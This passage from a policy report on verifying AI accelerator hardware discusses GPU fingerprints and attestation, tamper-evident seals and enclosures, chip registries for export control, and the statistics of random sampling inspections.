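| *A Proof of Concept SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function (PUF) Key Generation Mechanism* | Memory chips | 3–5%, or below 0.1% after screening | Not compared here |
| Van Aubel and colleagues | Nvidia GTX 295 | About 5% | 40–60% |
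| G-PUF | GPU | 9.9% | 55.6% |

The GTX 295 results look very close to the ideal case, but the team could no longer read the fingerprint after upgrading Nvidia's driver, which appeared to clear much of the memory first. Clearing memory is sensible because leftover data can reveal one user's work to another. The team also could not get a reading from a newer Nvidia card.

Van Aubel and colleagues also point out that a fingerprint gives little security if software can read it. An attacker with full control of the machine could read it once and repeat it afterwards, as with a reported serial number. They suggest that the fingerprint should never leave the processor, which would use it internally and output only the results.

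Heat and age are the main uncertainties for AI hardware. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi list temperature, voltage and aging as causes of changed bits. When Imam and colleagues heated their chips, an average of 42 of every 96 bits were too unstable to use. *Long-term continuous assessment of SRAM PUF and source of random numbers* (2020) reported more encouraging results from 16 Arduino boards, which are small hobbyist computers. Their noise was well within the range that error correction can handle. None of these tests reproduced the conditions inside an AI server, where a processor may run hot for years.

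Aging could also help an inspector. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi review attempts to train machine-learning models to tell new chips from aged ones by their SRAM patterns. If this worked on GPUs, it could help a buyer spot a worn unit sold as new. An identity key can't reveal wear, because it is just as valid on a worn GPU as on a new one.

### What a pass proves

Nvidia describes attestation as cryptographic proof that a GPU is "genuine and running authentic NVIDIA firmware." More exactly, a pass proves that the reply to the verifier was signed with a genuine key and that the reported measurements matched Nvidia's reference values. If the key has never left its GPU, the reply came from that GPU. A pass is much stronger evidence than a sticker, and a dummy server with copied labels could not produce one on its own.

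A passing result applies only to the components measured in the report. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi warn that a device with authentic chips may still be compromised if someone has replaced or modified other parts. A genuine GPU will give the same valid answer even if it has been moved to a different board or an extra device has been attached nearby. Finding such changes requires seals, enclosures or a physical examination.

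A pass also doesn't show where the answer came from. The nonce proves that the signature is fresh, but a machine in front of the inspector could pass on an answer from a real GPU in another building, and every cryptographic check would succeed. Imam and colleagues consider this kind of relay in their own system and conclude that the go-between is "nothing more than a wire," because it learns no secrets. That is reassuring for two devices that want to communicate privately, but it doesn't help an inspector establish whether the GPU is in the room. The inspector would need to control the connection to the GPU, or use location verification to limit how far away it could be.

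If eight different GPUs pass the identity check, the inspector knows that at least eight genuine units exist and are running. There could be others that nobody connected.

Finally, a GPU that is switched off cannot provide its identity. To check the boxes in the Super Micro warehouses this way, someone would have had to unpack a server, connect it to power and cooling, start it with suitable software and collect a report.

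A missing response is therefore hard to interpret, because the unit may be a dummy, or it may be faulty, unsupported or wrongly configured. Even a working GPU can fail to produce a result. Intel warns that its service returns an error if Nvidia's verifier is unavailable, and that a long delay may cause the nonce to expire. One of its software tools also fails if a single GPU in the machine is an unsupported model. An inspector who gets no response should repeat the check with a new nonce and a known-good connection, and then open the case.

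## Showing that a chip or server has been opened or altered

An attestation doesn't cover the board, cables or case around the chip that signs it, so checking the rest of the machine requires other evidence. A signed list of the parts that left the factory can reveal that someone has swapped one of them, and seals and enclosures can reveal that someone has opened the machine.

### Signed lists of parts

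The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes hardware security standards, has a format for such lists called a platform certificate. The computer's manufacturer signs the certificate, which names components by maker, model and serial number. It also refers to the machine's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with its own built-in key. This ties the list to one machine, because another machine's TPM couldn't prove it holds the same key. A company that changes the parts later, such as a reseller that adds memory, can sign a supplementary certificate recording the change.

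The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a guide to using these lists, *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, in 2022. When a computer arrives, the buyer checks the manufacturer's signature and confirms that the TPM holds the right key. The buyer then runs software that inventories the parts, compares them with the signed list and flags any differences. The buyer can repeat the comparison for as long as the machine is in use.

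For a compute tray in Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, a list of this kind would include four GPUs and two central processors. If the list recorded the unique identifier from each GPU's attestation, replacing a GPU would cause a mismatch even if the new one was genuine. Levin, writing for the consultancy Amida, describes a similar idea, in which the identities of individual chips are combined into a single identity for the whole system.

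Many parts have no secret key and only report a serial number, which is as unreliable as the one a server displays for its GPUs. The comparison therefore detects some changes much better than others.

| Change | Would the comparison notice it? |
|---|---|
| Someone swaps a GPU | Yes, if the GPU signs its identifier |
| Someone swaps a part that only reports a serial number | Only if the new part reports a different number |
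| Someone adds a part that the operating system can detect | Yes, if the software also looks for unlisted parts |
| Someone adds a part that the operating system cannot detect | No |
| Someone moves a listed GPU to another board | Only if the board has its own identity and the list pairs the two |
| Someone opens the case but leaves every part in place | No |
| Someone alters a part before the manufacturer signs the list | No |

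If the owner can sign the supplementary certificate for a repair, the owner can also make an improper swap look like routine maintenance. An inspector would want the signature of the manufacturer or of a repair firm that both sides trust.

Software can also create a parts list after delivery. Eclypsium's *Technical Blueprint Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* advertises a product that automatically generates hardware, firmware and software lists for AI servers. Such a list helps spot later changes, but it records only what the software found when it ran, so it can't show that the machine left the factory in that state.

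Nobody has settled what a list for an AI data center should contain. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, no security standard exists specifically for these facilities. Aarne's *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (2025) calls the existing technologies a patchwork and proposes linking component attestations with tamper-evident cameras and access controls throughout the building. Ruiloba Portilla's *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (2025) surveys existing standards as groundwork for minimum requirements.

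### Stickers, seals and photographed patterns

An inspector needs physical evidence to tell whether someone has opened a case and left the parts in place. bunnie studios' *Evaluating Precursor’s Hardware Security*, a blog post about a secure handheld device, starts with the "warranty void if removed" sticker. The sticker covers a screw that holds the case together, so anyone who takes the case apart has to puncture the sticker. Its main weakness is that someone can replace it with a duplicate, and even holographic stickers are not hard to obtain. An inspector therefore has to confirm that the sticker is both intact and original.

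A serial number on a mechanical seal makes a replacement seal easier to spot if the number is hard to forge. A better seal uses a random pattern like those sold for labels. If the pattern runs across a seam or a screw head, it can also show tampering, because opening the case disturbs it. Glitter set in nail polish is a cheap way to make such a pattern. Whoever seals the case photographs the glitter, and an inspector later takes another photograph and compares the two.

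Glitter on a device's screws leaves its ports exposed. Distrust, a security consultancy, describes a way to cover the whole device by vacuum-sealing it in a bag with colored filler and photographing the pattern. Distrust says it knows of no successful attack on this method when done properly. The photographs are the main risk, because comparisons become less reliable if the camera position or lighting varies, and someone could replace photographs that aren't cryptographically signed.

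A vacuum bag might suit a spare GPU in storage or transit, but a working server needs cooling, power and network cables, so its seals can cover only screws and seams. Each time a technician opens the case, someone trustworthy has to apply a new pattern and photograph it.

A seal also cannot reveal tampering that happened before someone attached it. *Security Printing and Seals*, a chapter in Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, warns that an opponent who can reach a security product before its installation can usually defeat it. A server's factory seal should therefore stay on until the data center's own seals and cameras are in place, because any gap would leave a period with no evidence of whether someone had tampered with the server.

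### The experience of nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used seals for decades to check whether anyone has opened containers of nuclear material between inspections. In the traditional design, a wire runs through the container's closure, and its ends meet inside a small metal cap. The agency records the unique marks inside each cap before issuing it. On a later visit, an inspector cuts the wire, fits a new seal and sends the old one to headquarters in Vienna, where staff compare the marks with the record.

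This check is thorough, but it uses up the seal, and the result comes only after the inspector has left. The IAEA also has seals that inspectors can check on the spot. Some contain a fiber-optic cable with a random pattern at its end, which the inspector photographs. Others are electronic and record when somebody opened them.

The agency's inspectors use cameras and material accounting records as well as seals, and they can remeasure the contents if a seal is broken. The seal may have broken by accident, so the damage is a reason to look more closely, not proof of cheating. For a server, the equivalent would be to request an attestation from every chip that can produce one and examine the boards.

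Some older seals have reportedly been compromised, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), which nevertheless recommends adapting nuclear seals and cameras for AI data centers. Petrie and Aarne cite a paper by Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, whose team at Los Alamos National Laboratory studied more than 200 kinds of seal. The team found that a seal's reliability depends heavily on how people use it, including how they store unused seals and whether inspectors know what signs of attack to look for.

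Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, developed SecuritySeal to make it harder for an intruder to replace a seal with a copy undetected. The seal contains a PUF that generates a private key. A reader checks the seal by sending it a challenge remotely. If someone has disturbed the PUF, the key changes and the seal can't give the right answer. Its developers claim that nobody can counterfeit it. A member of the project told Sandia Lab News that it "might not stop tampering" but would help show whether anyone had entered a protected space.

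Seals would be harder to use in AI data centers than in nuclear storage sites, because technicians open servers whenever something fails, while a container of nuclear material may stay closed from one inspection to the next. Each repair breaks a seal for a legitimate reason and adds another record to check.

### Enclosures that detect a breach

An enclosure can monitor itself between inspections. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) presents the most detailed public plan for enclosing AI chips, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), proposed in work for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In this design, a "guarantee processor" shares the enclosure with the AI chip and monitors the data and instructions passing between the chip and the outside world.

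The guarantee processor could sign statements about how the owner has used the chip, for example that training a model took less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the model. It could also enforce rules by blocking computations. Its design would be open source so that rival parties could audit it. The processor needs the enclosure because its statements would be worthless if someone could disconnect it or feed it false readings.

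Petrie and Aarne describe several ways for an enclosure to detect a breach. The walls could contain a long, folded conductor or a conductive mesh. A circuit inside would continuously compare the conductor's capacitance (its ability to hold electric charge) or the mesh's resistance with its normal value. Breaking the conductor or mesh changes the reading. An enclosure could also send radio waves around its interior and watch for changes in the response, although tests of one prototype had used only metal probes. Other sensors could monitor temperature and radiation. All of these sensors need power, so a battery has to run them while the server is unplugged.

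Alternatively, the enclosure can serve as its own fingerprint. The manufacturer embeds a mesh with random electrical properties in the enclosure's wall, and the device measures those properties to generate a secret key. A breach changes the measurements, so the device loses the key and can no longer sign attestations. The inspector only has to send a challenge and check the signature, instead of comparing photographs.

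A fingerprint enclosure needs no battery, but it may take seconds to generate the key, and some attacks could be over by then. Active sensors can react in milliseconds, so a careful design might use both. Heat and age would probably alter the mesh slightly, as they do the memory cells in a chip. The error correction would have to tolerate those changes without also tolerating a small breach.

The right response to a breach depends on what the enclosure protects. If it protects confidential data, the device should erase its data and keys. It should also alert somebody, so that nobody puts the compromised hardware back into service. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device could regularly send a signal that all is well, and inspectors could investigate any device that missed one.

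The device would have to disable the AI chip permanently before the owner could remove the controls if it is meant to stop the owner from breaking a rule in the future. Petrie and Aarne's options for disabling it include a surge of stored electricity, tiny one-time switches built into the chip, and a reactive material that burns out critical components. A design that only has to preserve evidence can omit all of these and probably the battery, which would make it simpler and quicker to build.

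### Cooling and repairs

Petrie and Aarne put the heat output of Nvidia's B200 at up to 1,200 watts, so a secure wall between the chip and its cooling plate would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. If the wall goes around the cooling plate instead, the heat still has to get through it. An air-cooled enclosure would need openings, perhaps filled with metal foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path inside. With liquid cooling, pipes could pass through the wall, or a sealed loop inside could transfer its heat to a second loop outside.

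A larger enclosure avoids some of this work. It could surround a tray, a rack or even an entire data center, and the larger it is, the less its design depends on a particular chip. But one breach would then give access to many GPUs, and more of them would be sealed inside when they needed repair.

Repairs are frequent. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's account of training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, a run with 466 interruptions in 54 days, more than eight a day. Hardware problems caused most of the unexpected ones. Only some interruptions require someone to open a server.

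Suppose that each GPU has a 5 percent chance of needing a repair in a given year, and that the failures are independent. The chance that an enclosure with n GPUs needs opening at least once that year is

P = 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

The chance that at least one GPU fails is 5 percent for a single GPU, about 34 percent for a server with eight and about 98 percent for a rack with 72. An enclosure that nobody may ever open would therefore need spare GPUs inside. Petrie and Aarne say spares would be easier to use in Nvidia's NVL72 racks, where the GPUs connect through central switches, than in Google's grid layout, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

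### Is evidence of tampering enough?

Petrie and Aarne argue that an enclosure used only for verification is sufficient if nobody could tamper with a large number of devices undetected, even if it doesn't prevent tampering. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips, so a cheater would gain little by altering a handful. They accept that an attacker may be able to defeat some seals, but think that doing so across much of a data center would be hard to hide.

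The argument applies to an owner who wants to appear honest. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya writes that deterring such an owner requires the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught to exceed the expected gain. Each additional device the owner alters is another chance to be caught.

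A simple example shows how much the number matters. Suppose an owner has 10,000 servers and has tampered with 1,000 of them. An inspector examines 50 at random, and the examination detects tampering only 20 percent of the time. Each examination then has a 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 chance of finding something, and the chance of at least one detection is about

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64 percent.

Even a fairly poor seal would therefore deter an owner if the loss from being caught were more than about 1.6 times the gain from tampering. If the owner had tampered with only ten servers, the chance of being caught would fall to about 1 percent.

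The calculation treats each detection as independent, which may be wrong. If an attacker finds a method that leaves no trace the inspector can recognize, the inspector will miss it whether ten servers are altered or 1,000. Cankaya notes that attackers could practice in secret on replicas and use only the methods that had proved reliable. For such an attacker, altering more servers raises the risk of being caught only if the work leaves other evidence, such as camera footage, building entry records or the memories of the people involved. Petrie and Aarne expect the risk of whistleblowers to keep such schemes small within companies, though they also cite Volkswagen, where dozens of employees were involved in modifying cars to cheat emissions tests. They think a state cheating on a treaty could run a much larger secret operation, perhaps with hundreds of people.

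Seals can also break by accident. If 1 percent do, an inspector who examines 50 servers has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one broken seal even if nobody has cheated. Owners who expect a broken seal to pass as an accident are less deterred from tampering, but a verifier who treats every broken seal as cheating will make false accusations. Cankaya proposes measuring the usual false-alarm rate beforehand and agreeing on steps for investigating each alarm until both sides know its cause.

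The difficulty of tampering with thousands of devices doesn't protect a valuable AI model, because one compromised device may be enough to steal it. Tamper evidence also can't restrain an owner who no longer cares about being caught. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge this, and for commitments about future use they call for enclosures that disable the chip in response to tampering.

The argument is reasonable for checking what an owner has already done with a large number of chips, but only if inspections take place, other evidence backs up the enclosure, and tampering is expensive for each device. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures now available, and say the cost per device is hard to estimate.

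### Prototypes and products in 2026

In April 2026, Ansari rated flexHEG as still requiring research and development, a category for plausible ideas that lack working prototypes. Parts of the design exist, however. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that monitors an accelerator by measuring its power use in detail. A tamper-proof GPU hardware project listed in the PL Network directory says it has demonstrated prototypes at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere and has raised philanthropic seed funding. TamperSec, which develops enclosures for AI hardware, sought an engineer to design and prototype them, according to a LessWrong recruitment post by jonathan h.

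*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) lists tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators among proposed solutions, citing work by Happel from the same year. There appears to be no published test in which independent attackers tried to break into an enclosure around a working data-center GPU.

The closest finished products are enclosures that protect cryptographic processors, which handle secret keys for banks and other organizations. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government standard for such equipment. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Manufacturers would have to adapt the enclosures to the shape of AI hardware and to its much greater heat.

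Petrie and Aarne estimated that adapting existing tamper-evidence methods to AI data centers would take two to ten person-years and could produce something deployable in one to three years. They wanted outside experts to try to defeat the result. They put the cost of a wider flexHEG program at $10 million to $100 million and hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks unlikely. Building the guarantee processor into new AI chips would take longer. They estimated that the new chips would displace older ones in leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer started work. A faster option would be to replace the network interface controller, which connects a server to the data center's network.

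Other proposals protect the building instead of the chip. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) says that proven technologies are enough to build facilities today that can protect AI models from the most capable states. Those facilities protect the operator from outsiders, but an inspector may have to guard against the operator.

Cankaya's design assumes the operator might cheat, and it relies more on guards and monitoring than on seals. The verifier would continuously monitor who enters the data center and which devices they touch, and would inspect a random sample of the equipment. Seals and PUFs would only be an extra layer, because Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to rule out tampering by a highly capable state without physically guarding the hardware.

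## Keeping a chip registry and inspecting a sample

Keys, marks and seals help an inspector only if there is a record to compare them with, and no complete record exists for exported AI chips. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, a 2023 paper by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, said that BIS, the US export-control agency, had no reliable way of knowing where chips were supposed to be. It proposed that BIS set up a registry of exported AI chips and inspect a random sample of them.

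Three years later, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe much the same gap in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. BIS has license applications and export filings, which list quantities and end users. These show how much a company has received over time, but not what is on its premises now. BIS's general record-keeping rules do not cover inventory logs, but data centers in its Validated End User program must keep them and report twice a year.

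An officer without a list can still spot obvious signs of fraud, such as a building too small to hold all the chips its owner has bought, but can't tell whether a particular GPU belongs there.

### Where the record begins

Sastry and colleagues suggest requiring chip producers, sellers and resellers to report every transfer, with a unique identifier added to each chip during production. In 2024 they considered how to add the identifier cheaply without harming the chip an open question. Recent Nvidia GPUs already have a unique identifier, backed by their built-in key, so a registry could record that.

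*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes tracking chips from fabrication through testing, packaging and installation in a monitored data center. Starting before the first sale matters because some chips leave the factory without being sold properly. In Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market*, a manager at the test-equipment company Teradyne recalled customers returning chips that had failed testing and should never have reached them. A registry that began at the first sale would have no entry for these chips.

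An industry standard, SEMI E142, covers part of this early record by linking manufacturing data to each die's position on the wafer and its place in the package. Semiconductor Engineering reports that packaging companies, which have thin profit margins, were slow to adopt the standard, and that some are now losing business because they haven't adopted it. SEMI, the industry association behind the standard, has also begun work on an international framework for chip identifiers.

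The finished package is probably the best unit to register for an AI accelerator, because it contains the key and stays in one piece when a technician moves it to another board. The registry entry can then refer to the dies inside the package and to the board and server that hold it.

A factory could also make chips and leave them out of the registry. Sastry and colleagues call these "ghost chips" and think they are unlikely, because leading-edge factories are very hard to build and existing manufacturers have little reason to underreport. If doubts arose, officials could put measuring instruments on the manufacturing equipment or look for undeclared purchases of materials. As of 2023, according to Ansari, fewer than two dozen facilities could make chips more advanced than the 14-nanometer generation. Ansari rates registries as feasible in the near term.

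### What an entry contains

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a central database of serial numbers, ownership history, locations, declared uses and transfers between organizations or countries. Customs officers would compare shipments with the database and seize undeclared hardware. This would help with unregistered GPUs only if officers recognized the goods as GPUs. The false SANDKYAN labels in the Houston case were allegedly meant to prevent that.

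The US standards institute NIST has described the structure of such records in more detail, for manufactured goods in general. Its draft *Supply Chain Traceability* (Pease, Wallace and colleagues, 2025) defines a record as a description of one event in an item's life. Each record gives the type of event, the organization and site responsible, the item's identifier, and links to earlier records. It also gives the time the event happened and the time someone recorded it. A long gap between the two could be a reason to ask questions.

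Each link stores a hash of the earlier record, so if someone later edits that record, the mismatched hashes reveal the change. For example, a GPU maker records making a GPU, then adds a linked record when it ships the GPU. When the server maker receives the GPU, it adds a record that links to the shipping record. When it installs the GPU, it adds another that links to the record of receipt. A buyer with the latest link can follow the chain back to the manufacturing record.

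A matching hash proves that nobody has changed a record, but not that the record was true. In the Super Micro case, Company-1 allegedly supplied false documents to show that it was using the servers. It could have entered the same claim in a registry, and the hash would still have matched.

The links also trace a chip back to its origin, which helps buyers, but export officers usually want to trace a chip forward from the factory to find out where it went. Pease and colleagues note that tracing items forward carries greater privacy risks.

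NIST published the final version in September 2026 as *Supply Chain Traceability Principles*. In it, Pease, Wallace and colleagues present a system that needs no central repository and lets companies share only the data others need. According to NIST's *Finalized Manufacturing Supply Chain Traceability Meta-Framework*, a software implementation was still under final review at the time of the announcement.

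### Sales, repairs, losses and scrap

The 2025 draft defines five event types and leaves most of what happens after installation to future work. The table applies these events to a GPU.

| Event | Who could report it | Treatment in NIST's 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chip designer or contract manufacturer | Defined ("make") |
| Installation in a board or server | Server maker | Defined ("assemble") |
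| Dispatch | Seller | Defined ("ship") |
| Arrival | Buyer | Defined ("receive") |
| Start of use | Data-center operator | Defined ("employ") |
| Return or repair | Owner and repair firm | Future work |
| Resale, lease or move abroad after installation | Old and new holders | Future work |
| Scrapping | Owner or recycler | Future work |
| Loss or theft | Owner | Not listed |

The lower half of the table matters more for a registry meant to catch diversion. The first sale of the Gigabyte server found in Shanghai can be traced, but the public record does not show how the server got from Malaysia to China. CNAS therefore proposes requiring owners to report when they resell, lose or destroy a chip. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes a similar proposal, with mandatory reports of possession, transfer and decommissioning.

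Comparing the seller's and buyer's reports of a sale is a simple way to check for missing chips. If the seller reports shipping 500 GPUs and the buyer reports receiving 480, somebody has to account for the other 20. This doesn't work if the buyer and seller collude, or if an owner moves chips without reporting a sale.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes holding the last recorded owner responsible for a diverted chip. This would give each company a reason to check its customer and report the sale promptly. The rule deters less when the last recorded owner is a shell company with no assets and no staff within reach of the law.

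An owner could falsely report a diverted chip as scrapped. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, a stock of 20 million chips would produce about 90,000 genuine replacements a year, and 10,000 false reports would be hard to spot in the total. Inspectors would therefore have to sample the scrapping reports as well, for example by asking to see the dead chip or the recycler's records.

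### Who may read it

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) objected to several parts of NIST's draft. It said the draft left out contract manufacturers, distributors, and companies that design chips but don't manufacture them. This is a serious omission for AI chips, because Nvidia designs its GPUs and TSMC makes them. The two companies would need to agree on which of them creates the first record.

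The association also worried about trade secrets. A chip company's customers may compete with it, and its distributors may work for its rivals. Someone who could search the records in bulk could work out a company's sales, suppliers and customers. The association wanted limits on who could search, how often and for what. It also wanted the system to store only links to data, with each company keeping its own data. NIST had already proposed access controls and limits on the rate of searches in its draft.

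These limits conflict with random inspection, because an inspector needs a complete list of chips to draw from. With scattered records, an inspector can look up a chip already in hand but can't pick one at random from a million. Sampling requires only a list of chip identifiers and current holders, without any manufacturing data. Even that list would show how many GPUs each company has, so officials would have to protect it from spies and competitors.

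Sastry and colleagues also worry that a registry could invade privacy and that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse it, and they ask whether it could exempt small users. CNAS suggested exempting purchases of eight or fewer chips from inspection, as long as such sales remained a small part of the market. The condition matters because a smuggler could split a large order into many small ones.

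The association's final objection was that tracing chips cannot reliably reveal tampering, particularly by skilled and well-funded adversaries. It said that comparing a chip with a trusted reference sample might reveal it, but would be too slow and expensive to do widely. These limits support combining a registry with physical inspection of a sample of chips.

### Chips sold before the registry

Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to enter a registry when their owners declare them at the start of an agreement. An honest owner can prepare the declaration from purchase records and the identifiers of running GPUs, but someone who has already diverted chips has a reason not to declare them.

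Research based on public sources indicates roughly how many declarations officials could check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

Locating the chips was much harder. Epoch AI identified data centers containing about 3 million chips, only 15 percent of the total, although it looked only for large data centers. Manufacturers' sales records would fill some of the gaps because they list the first buyer, but a used GPU may have been resold several times.

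An inspector who samples from the registry will never select a chip that isn't in it, however many chips the program checks. Finding undeclared chips requires other evidence, such as customs data, informants or unexplained electricity use.

### The 2023 inspection plan

CNAS set out its program as a sequence of steps, and Avellar and Grunewald later added detail:

1. **Random selection.** Every two weeks, BIS draws identifiers at random from the registry.
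2. **Short notice.** BIS tells the owners to submit those chips for inspection. The cheapest method is to send them to a nearby US Commercial Service office, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest a deadline of 24 to 48 hours.
3. **Reading the identifier.** Staff compare the chip's identifier with the registry. They also check the shipping receipt to see where the package came from.
4. **Looking for tampering.** Staff examine the chip with a high-resolution camera.
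5. **Return or follow-up.** If everything matches, the chip goes back within a day or two. If it doesn't, BIS can investigate the owner and previous owners, visit the site, or temporarily bar the owner from buying more.

Random selection prevents the owner from preparing only the units that an inspector will see. The short deadline is meant to ensure that the chip was already in the country. CNAS assumed that bringing a chip from China or Russia in time would be impractical or easy to detect. This assumption seems less certain for countries with frequent direct flights to China, so the shipping receipt is important evidence.

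Sending a chip to inspectors gives them more control than a warehouse visit does. They can choose the equipment, supply the power and request an attestation over a connection they control. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking serial numbers first and then using attestation for confirmation. They warn that office staff would need training to recognize swapped serial numbers and replicas.

The plan suits GPUs that a technician can remove individually. In Nvidia's current racks, two GPUs share a board with a central processor, so an owner would probably have to send the whole board. CNAS budgeted $50 to ship a GPU and $10,000 for a camera and scanner. Those amounts may be too low for a large liquid-cooled board that needs special equipment to turn on.

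On-site inspection avoids the shipping but costs more in travel. Inspectors would receive an inventory and a rack map beforehand, then check a random sample of serial numbers and confirm that the machines work. Avellar and Grunewald also recommend getting the names and credentials of the company's representatives in advance, because one of the Super Micro defendants allegedly posed as a member of a law firm.

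A live video tour is cheaper than a visit. The inspector directs an employee with a camera to particular racks and might ask the employee to hold up a code to show that the video is live. Avellar and Grunewald rate this less effective than a visit or a return request, partly because AI can now generate a convincing fake video feed.

### How many chips to inspect

CNAS wanted enough inspections to detect large-scale smuggling, not every missing chip. Suppose that a registry lists S chips and N of them are missing. A randomly chosen chip has a 1 − N/S chance of being where it should be. The chance that n random choices all miss the problem is therefore (1 − N/S)ⁿ. To find at least one missing chip with probability p, an inspector needs

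n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S).

CNAS used a stock of 1 million exported chips, a threshold of 10,000 missing and a confidence of 90 percent:

n = ln(0.1) / ln(0.99) ≈ 229.

That is about 230 inspections every six months, or 460 a year. CNAS rounds this up to one in 2,000 chips a year.

The 90 percent figure is the chance that the sample would include at least one missing chip if 10,000 were missing. A clean sample does not mean there is a 90 percent chance that nobody is smuggling. If 1,000 chips were missing, the sample would probably still be clean, because 230 inspections would have only about a 21 percent chance of finding one.

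The threshold is far above the tens or hundreds of smuggled chips a year that CNAS itself considered acceptable. To detect 100 missing chips in a million with the same confidence, BIS would need about 23,000 inspections in each period. The program could help show that nobody had diverted enough chips for a large cluster, but smaller smuggling operations would mostly go undetected.

With Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million chips and the same threshold, the formula gives about 4,650 inspections per period, or 9,300 a year. An export program would need fewer, because the figure is a worldwide count that includes chips in the United States. An international agreement that covered every country's chips would need closer to 9,300.

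Only the ratio N/S matters in the formula, so 230 inspections would still be enough if officials raised the threshold to 202,000 missing chips as the stock grew to 20.2 million. But 10,000 newer chips can do more than 10,000 chips could in 2023, so there is little reason to tolerate a larger loss.

CNAS suggested checking trusted cloud companies less often. If inspectors could safely ignore 800,000 of the million chips, they would need only about 45 inspections to detect that 10,000 of the other 200,000 were missing. This works only if inspectors judge correctly which companies to trust. Super Micro was an established American supplier, yet one of its co-founders is among the accused.

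Checking many chips at one site can also make a sample less likely to detect diversion. Suppose that 100 customers own 10,000 chips each, and one of them has diverted its entire stock. If an inspector draws 230 chips at random from the whole registry, there is a 90 percent chance that at least one belongs to that customer. If the inspector instead picks 23 customers at random and checks ten chips at each, the total is still 230 chips, but the chance of visiting that customer is only 23 percent.

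### Checks that miss substitutions

CNAS's formula assumes that the inspector recognizes every problem. That is reasonable when an owner has nothing to present, but an owner might instead present a dummy or a different chip with copied markings. If the inspector notices a fraction d of such substitutions, the chance of catching a missing chip on each draw falls from N/S to d × N/S, and the formula becomes

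n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − d × N/S).

The table gives the number of inspections needed per six-month period to detect 10,000 missing chips with 90 percent confidence, if the owners present a substitute every time.

| Share of substitutions noticed | Stock of 1 million | Stock of 20.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 230 | 4,650 |
| 50% | 460 | 9,300 |
| 20% | 1,150 | 23,300 |
| 10% | 2,300 | 46,500 |
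| 0% | No number is enough | No number is enough |

The check in the last row reads only stickers, which can be moved, so counting more units would not help. In its own audit, Super Micro counted 2,107 units, about nine times the sample that CNAS's example requires, and allegedly still missed the dummies.

Improving the check can therefore help more than adding inspectors. If reading the chip's key raised the share of substitutions that inspectors notice from 10 to 50 percent, BIS could reach the same confidence with a fifth as many inspections. Nobody has published how often officials notice a substituted GPU, but BIS could measure it by mixing known substitutes into the chips its inspectors check and counting how many they catch.

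### False alarms

Inspectors will also flag some genuine chips, for example because of a scratched label or an unrecorded repair. If they flag 1 percent of genuine chips, 460 inspections a year will produce about five false alarms.

In CNAS's example, 1 percent of the chips are missing, so the same 460 inspections would also find about five real cases. An inspector would have about ten flagged chips and no immediate way to tell which cases were real. Even if nobody had diverted any chips, there would be a 90 percent chance of at least one false alarm in each six-month period.

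The ratio of false alarms to real cases is higher for the larger stock. If 10,000 of 20.2 million chips were missing, a year's 9,300 inspections would find about five real cases and produce about 93 false alarms.

### A failed, missing or unreadable chip

Avellar and Grunewald say that a late or missing chip, or one with signs of tampering, should lead to further investigation or a site visit. The right first step depends on the problem.

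| Result | Possible innocent cause | First steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chip does not arrive in time | Shipping delay, unreported sale or scrapping | Check the carrier's records, ask for proof of sale or disposal, then visit the site |
| Identifier belongs to a different chip | Unrecorded repair, clerical error | Keep the chip, look up its own entry, ask the owner to produce the right one |
| Serial number matches but the label looks altered | Wear, replacement label | Read the chip's key and compare it with the registry |
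| Key does not match the printed number | Enrolment mistake | Ask the manufacturer to check its factory records, and inspect other chips from the same owner |
| Chip does not respond | Fault, unsupported model, bad connection | Repeat the test on equipment known to work, then have the manufacturer examine the chip |

An inspector should not accept a substitute when the owner doesn't present a selected chip. If the owner says the selected GPU failed last week and offers the one next to it, accepting the offer in effect lets the owner choose part of the sample. An owner could hide any diverted chip this way by claiming it had failed. The inspector should keep the original chip in the results as unresolved until the owner produces it or proves what happened to it.

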